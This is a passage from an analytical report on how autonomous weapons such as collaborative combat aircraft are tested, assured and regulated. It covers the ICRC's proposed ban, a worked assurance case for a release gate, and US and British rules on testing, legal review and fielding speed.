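The ICRC wants a stricter limit. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, chiefly because their effects are indiscriminate. The ICRC renewed the call with the UN in August 2026, before a review conference scheduled for that November. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ban would cover weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, whether because of their design or how the operator uses them. The ICRC would also ban autonomous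 weapons that target people. According to Defense One (2021), it wants restrictions on the rest, such as limits on where and for how long forces may use them, and arrangements that let a person intervene in time. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the publication that this approach was nuanced.

Armies accept that commanders cannot predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, because they have measured how widely shells scatter. One objection is that a recogniser with a known error rate could be acceptable for the same reason. The ICRC's best answer is that a recogniser's mistakes depend on what is in the area, while a shell scatters in roughly the same way whoever is underneath it. In the launcher example, the share of false alarms rose from 2% to 91% without any change to the software. A commander could therefore learn very little about the next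 attack from an error rate measured on a test range.

Supporters of bounded missions can use the same example. If commanders allow the recogniser to operate only over a military site with 20 launchers and 20 other vehicles, it will raise 19 real alarms and, on average, fewer than one false one. Limits on place, time and type of target can make a mediocre recogniser fairly safe, and they leave testers far fewer conditions to cover. Requiring a person to authorise each attack adds a further check, and Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence that training makes it more effective. A CCA that fires only on a human operator's order would fall outside the ICRC's proposed ban, since the ICRC defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets themselves.

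The main risk with this approach is that forces loosen the limits in war. The ICRC (2026) sees a trend towards relaxing the restrictions on where forces may use autonomous weapons and against what. Human checks can also weaken as forces use software to attack more targets with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the smaller team approves as many targets, each person has about 100 times as many to consider. Some of the old staff's work was surely clerical, which software can do well, but some of those people may also have noticed when a target was wrong.

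The case for bounded missions is strongest over open sea or against a missile heading for a ship, where there are few civilians and testers can reproduce much of what the system will encounter. It is weakest, and the ICRC's objection more persuasive, for a weapon that searches a town for vehicles or people, because testers can't reproduce the mix of people and vehicles in advance and the enemy has a strong reason to change it.

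## From test results to permission to field

Limits on where and when forces may use a weapon help only if the weapon stays within them. Someone therefore has to combine the results from rigs, flights and firings into an argument that it will do so. Engineers call this argument an assurance case. It divides a claim about a system in a particular use into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

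### A small assurance case

The claim that "the aircraft will not release a weapon outside the authorised area" is easier to support than most claims about an armed aircraft, because a simple program can enforce it without any information about how the agent works, much like the run-time assurance on the X-62A. Suppose such a program, a release gate, compares the aircraft's position with a boundary that the crew loaded before take-off, and keeps the missile locked in place unless the aircraft is inside that boundary.

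The claim still needs narrowing. "The aircraft" has to mean one type of airframe with one version of the software, and "release" covers only the moment the missile leaves. A missile that averages 900 metres per second for 30 seconds travels 27 kilometres, so an aircraft well inside the boundary could hit something far outside it. Any assurance about where the missile ends up requires a separate claim with its own evidence.

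| Sub-claim | Where the evidence comes from | Assumption behind using it in combat | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loaded boundary is the one the commander authorised | Ground check of the aircraft with its final software and mission file | Crews load files as carefully in war as in tests | A late change that reaches only some of the aircraft |
| The aircraft knows its position accurately enough | Flights, some without satellite navigation | Enemy jamming lasts no longer than it did in the tests | A false satellite signal that the aircraft accepts |
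| The gate blocks every request from outside the boundary | Mathematical proof and a search through simulated runs | The installed program is the one that engineers analysed | An update that alters the gate |
| Nothing can bypass the gate | Wiring inspection, and deliberate faults on a hardware rig | Production aircraft have the same wiring as the rig | An emergency-jettison circuit that the engineers forgot |
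| The missile leaves soon after the gate's check | Timing on the rig and in live firings | The computer is no busier in combat | A launch that hangs for several seconds |

The gate needs a safety margin, because the aircraft's position is uncertain and the aircraft keeps moving between the check and the launch. The margin has to be at least

e + vt

where e is the largest position error, v is the aircraft's speed and t is the longest delay. After half an hour without satellite navigation, instrument drift could put the aircraft's position off by about 740 metres. At 250 metres per second, a two-second delay adds 500 metres. The gate should therefore stop allowing releases about 1,240 metres before the boundary. But if the enemy jams satellite navigation for an hour, the position error grows to about 1,480 metres and the margin is 740 metres too small. The gate would then work exactly as its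 designers intended, and the aircraft could still fire from outside the area.

A gate that never opened would satisfy the claim, but it would not meet Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The assurance case therefore also needs a claim that the gate opens when it should, and a wider margin makes that claim harder to satisfy.

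The sub-claims combine in a simple way. If the failure of any one of them could cause a release outside the area, then

chance of a release outside the area ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + q

where each p is the chance that one sub-claim fails although the assumptions hold, and q is the chance that at least one assumption is false. The failures don't have to be independent for this to work. If each p is one in 10,000, they add up to 0.05%. If there is also a 2% chance that an assumption is false, the bound is 2.05%, and almost all of it comes from q. More simulated runs would reduce only p₃, the chance that the gate fails to block a request. The bound also depends on having listed every way to cause the accident, which no formula can check.

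### Where the argument is weak

Staged testing works because each stage checks some of the assumptions made in the previous one. In simulation, testers assume that the aircraft's computer can run the software fast enough, which they then check on the rig. Rig tests still rely on a model of how the aircraft flies, so live flights are needed to check that model. Any assumption that no later stage checks will still be untested when the system is used in combat.

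One weak point is the validity of the simulator. Suppose the simulated position errors are random, while real ones drift steadily in one direction. A gate that averages several readings will look much more accurate in simulation than in the air. A flight with the satellite signal switched off would reveal the difference, but a flight with good reception would make the simulator look accurate.

Software changes made after testing can also invalidate the proof. Keeping the gate separate from the agent helps a great deal, because engineers can then retrain the agent without repeating the proof. But the separation may be incomplete. If the two programs share a computer and the new agent needs more processing time, the delay between the check and the launch might grow from two seconds to five. The necessary margin would then increase by 750 metres, even though nobody had changed the gate.

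Forces may also use the aircraft outside the conditions of the tests. Suppose a commander authorises a strip of sea two kilometres wide. With a margin of 1,240 metres on each side, the gate will not open anywhere in the strip. A squadron that needs the aircraft that day will want the engineers to shrink the margin, and they may agree because satellite reception is good at the time. But the test evidence doesn't cover the smaller margin, and reception can worsen during the flight.

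### What binds American programmes

Directive 3000.09 binds the whole department. It requires rigorous verification and validation, which are checks that a system matches its design and does what its users need, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Together, these checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an adaptive enemy and completes engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within those limits, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. This requirement is similar to the claim about the release gate, but broader because it covers the whole engagement.

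The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It requires the department's under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until such thresholds exist for a type of weapon, a programme that accepts one failure in 100 releases and another that accepts one in 10,000 could both claim to comply.

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In practice, this covers training, doctrine and controls. Operators need to see the system's status, understand which actions are theirs, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a defence official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop".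 The directive does not require this, since it allows autonomous weapons.

#### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research under secretary for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

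Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, and so are supervised systems that defend ships, bases or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. The CCAs are presumably exempt as semi-autonomous weapons. The directive's testing rules still apply to them, but three senior officials do not have to confirm that the testing was good enough.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. The criticism needs some qualification, because the waiver clause covers the senior review and not the separate section on testing, so a programme with a waiver must still test its weapon. But the waiver removes the senior check on whether it has done so, when the programme is under the most pressure to skip steps.

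#### Retesting after changes

After initial operational testing, programmes must test further software changes to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. The directive organises this testing around "operating states" and the possible moves between them. For the CCA in the example, the states might be "patrolling", "armed" and "position lost". A new state needs its own testing, and adding a move from "position lost" to "armed" may require the testers to repeat operational testing of the whole system.

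This is a sensible way to control changes to ordinary software, where new behaviour usually comes from new code. It suits learned agents less well, because retraining can change what an agent does in thousands of situations without adding a state or a route between states. The weapon would then appear unchanged by this measure. The directive also has a broader safeguard that requires programmes to monitor whether any change to the design or the surroundings calls for more testing, but it works only if someone notices the change.

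The directive also requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already reviewed. It doesn't define the phrase. Fifty updates could each be too small to require a review but together produce a very different weapon. A programme could prevent this by comparing every version with the one officials approved, not with the version before it.

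Testers also have to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways. Quick correction is valuable in war, but each correction changes the weapon that was tested, so some of the evidence behind its approval no longer applies.

Another instruction, in force since September 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. This review would work well for the release gate, which might be short enough to read, but a reviewer can't read a retrained neural network in the same way.

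### The operational-test manual and its exclusion

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but it explicitly excludes reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers, because supervised learning had the most mature test methods. The manual therefore covers a program that recognises launchers in pictures, but not tactics the aircraft carrying it learned through reinforcement learning.

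Its most useful rule concerns test data. Developers may use one set of examples to train a program, another to tune it, and a third, shared with the testers, to assess it. The testers also keep an independent set that has no examples in common with the others and that the developers never see. This set has to include unfamiliar situations and should grow over time.

Keeping test data secret from developers matters even if they are honest. Suppose a company trains 50 versions of a recogniser, each of which is right 80% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will probably score about 89% by luck. The company will naturally choose that version and report its score, but that version should score only about 80% on 100 new pictures.

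The manual also requires plans for after the weapon enters service. Programmes must decide in advance which events will trigger new tests. Testers must help detect when incoming data no longer resemble earlier data, and must support automatic alerts and a way to return to an older version. They must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

The directive's testing rules still apply to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but the agent's testers have no equally detailed procedure to follow. They could adapt the rule on independent data by replacing unseen pictures with opponents, starting positions and perhaps a whole simulator that the developers had never used. Building a second simulator costs far more than setting aside photographs, so programmes are unlikely to do it unless required to.

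#### Accrediting a simulator

For simulation results that support an operational evaluation, the manual refers programmes to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. The process has three parts. Verification checks that the simulator's software does what its designers specified. Validation compares its output with the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulator for that use.

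Accreditation applies only to a particular use. An official might accept a navigation model for flights with good satellite reception after comparing it with dozens of such flights, but that comparison would provide almost no evidence of the model's accuracy during an hour of jamming. For the release gate, a useful accreditation would state that the simulated position error stays within, say, 50 metres of the real one for up to 30 minutes without a satellite signal. Engineers could then add the 50 metres to the margin and would know that the evidence does not cover longer outages.

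Manual 5000.101 treats simulation as a complement to live data. It also requires testers to track the hardware and software versions they use in mixed live and simulated tests, because a change to the simulator can invalidate earlier results as easily as a change to the weapon.

#### Advice

The two developmental-test guidebooks of February and September 2025 explain better than the binding documents why autonomous systems are hard to test, but programmes don't have to follow them. Neither the manual nor the AI guidebook fully covers reinforcement learning, the method used to train the dogfighting agents, so American testers have little official guidance on it.

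A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI has a similar status. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memo's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

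The three "don't know" answers suggest that plans for monitoring can remain undecided while a system is being built, even though the argument for a changing system depends on monitoring. They don't prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also too few for a reliable percentage.

### The unfinished revision and the Senate bill

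The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. News coverage up to early December appears to mention neither a new version nor a missed deadline, so it is unclear whether the department issued the revision and what it would change about testing. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

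Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation-bias studies described earlier, worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the department would move too fast, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the revision would include. Horowitz is probably right about faults that make a weapon useless, but commanders have less incentive to find faults that rarely affect the mission and occasionally kill a bystander.

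CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the wider change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would affect CCAs such as the YFQ-44A, which received its first target track from outside the aircraft. Testing the aircraft alone does little to show whether such a track is correct. If the software that produced the track counted as part of a weapon system, testers would have to examine it too.

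Some senators want to put much of the directive into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require a review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. The research under secretary would be the main reviewer and would consult the vice chairman on the second review. The bill would also require the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent operational testing office, to ensure that systems are tested realistically and retested after changes.

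Each verification would last three years. An expiry date is better than an approval that lasts until someone notices a substantial difference, but three years is a long time for learned software. A team that updated its agent every week would produce about 156 versions before the next review. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" as already verified, so, like the directive, it would have trouble with gradual change.

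Under one of its exceptions, the defense secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. That finding would depend heavily on test results. Live trials alone could hardly prove a very low failure rate, so the secretary would almost certainly have to rely on simulation, and the committees would have those 30 days to judge whether the simulator was accurate enough to rely on.

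*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could show patterns that are not visible within a single programme, especially if it included the number of flights or uses. The House committee's version would mainly require the Pentagon to update the directive and would leave it more discretion. Neither text had become law when Liang wrote.

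### Cuts to the test office

The office that would carry out much of this work has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that the 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

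The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the cuts to the office don't stop the tests. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes, judges whether the results are good enough, and reports separately from the officials who buy the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, programmes also collect data after initial operational testing, and test new operating states, "as directed" by the office's director. With fewer staff, the office can review fewer plans and give fewer directions, and a programme that receives none may do less retesting without breaking the directive.

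The cuts' effect on weapons is much harder to establish than their effect on staff. A fault that no tester looked for leaves no record until it causes an accident, and accidents can also have other causes. The YFQ-42A crashed during developmental flying, so the crash is not good evidence about an office that oversees operational tests. A better early measure would be how many autonomous programmes' plans the office reviewed before and after the cuts, and how often it demanded changes.

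### Britain and the legal review of weapons

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The first part is mandatory within the ministry and covers an AI system from planning to disposal. Each major part of the ministry needs a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. JSP 936 covers much more than Directive 3000.09, including office and logistics software as well as weapons, but it gives testers less guidance on how to examine a particular weapon.

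British practice also relies more on assurance cases. Defence safety standards have long required contractors to produce one about safety, called a safety case, while under the American directive officials verify a list of separate findings. The British method makes it easier to see which assumption connects a simulator result to a claim about combat. A list can leave that assumption unstated even when every item on it is true.

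But a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they were only documenting a conclusion they already held. A developer with a thousand successful simulated missions could easily make the same mistake. One protection is to pay someone outside the programme to try to refute each sub-claim.

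#### Article 36

Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before development and another legal review before fielding.

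Article 36 doesn't specify how a government should conduct the review or require anyone to publish the result. For a conventional bomb, the lawyers can work from fairly stable facts about blast and accuracy. For an autonomous weapon, they depend on the testers. The lawyers might find a weapon lawful over open sea because the release gate keeps it there and testers have shown that it can recognise warships. That conclusion would not carry over to a harbour full of fishing boats, even for an identical weapon.

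Retraining creates a harder problem because the lawyers' earlier conclusion may rest on an error rate that no longer applies once engineers change how a weapon recognises targets. Repeating the full legal review for every update would be impractical for a team that makes one each week. As a compromise, the lawyers could state the facts they relied on, such as a maximum rate of false alarms over a certain kind of terrain. Testers could then approve updates that stay within those limits and return the others for legal review. This would work only if the tests measured those facts properly.

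### Speed and independence

Supporters of faster fielding point out that soldiers can die while officials wait for better evidence. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Officials may grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

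The argument is strongest for defences of this kind. In an invented example, a base faces 20 drone attacks a month and stops half of them. A new system would stop 80%, so six more drones would get through for each month of delay, or 18 during three months of further testing. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it fire on one friendly aircraft a month, and the extra tests would certainly find it. Over a year, testing would prevent an average of 1.2 such shots. Whether that justifies 18 more drone strikes depends on what the drones hit and who is aboard the aircraft.

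If the base faces no attacks, the delay does no harm in the short run and the same testing is clearly worthwhile. Much of the pressure for speed now applies to weapons that aren't needed against ongoing attacks. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon has created a team, Project Agincourt, to plan it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is hurrying because of competition with other countries' forces. That is a serious concern, but the harm from each month of delay is much harder to estimate than the harm from drones hitting a base.

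Users also find faults that testers miss. The Ukrainian developers described earlier learned from combat about new decoys and camouflage that no test range could have supplied. Early fielding can therefore improve a weapon if only a few units receive it, they use it in conditions the tests have covered, and they report what goes wrong. A time-limited approval suits this well. The CCA in the example could enter service with its release gate approved only for large areas and good satellite reception, and officials could widen the approval as evidence from jammed flights came in.

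Some of the memo's other measures should save time while losing little evidence. Repeating an identical safety review because a different service bought the weapon adds hardly any. Sharing results is riskier when the surroundings differ. Approvers have to use existing documentation to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone can threaten a desert outpost and a base beside a busy airport, where the danger to friendly aircraft is very different.

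The argument for independent testers is that developers leave out information, often for understandable reasons. The company announcements described earlier often omitted the list of test points or the number of attempts. These omissions don't mean that the weapons are bad, but an official who had only the announcements could not fill in the table for the release gate, let alone for a claim about choosing targets.

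Independent testing doesn't guarantee a good result either, because officials can ignore the findings, as they did with Patriot's identification system. Testers need access to the raw data, which Manual 5000.101 requires, and a decision-maker who will delay a weapon because of their findings. Ordering production before the first missile shot, as the Air Force did with both CCAs, makes such a delay more expensive.

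Plans for the new command raise the question of who should judge whether its weapons are ready. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Project Agincourt's acquisition process will emphasise "rapid testing and fielding". The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command for robotic systems and give it authority over operational tests. This would let people who understand the weapons test them without waiting for another organisation. But the same commander would be responsible for fielding autonomous weapons on time and for deciding whether they were ready. If Congress gives a command both jobs, Congress has a strong reason to restore the outside test office's staff, since that office could look at the same data without a deadline to meet.
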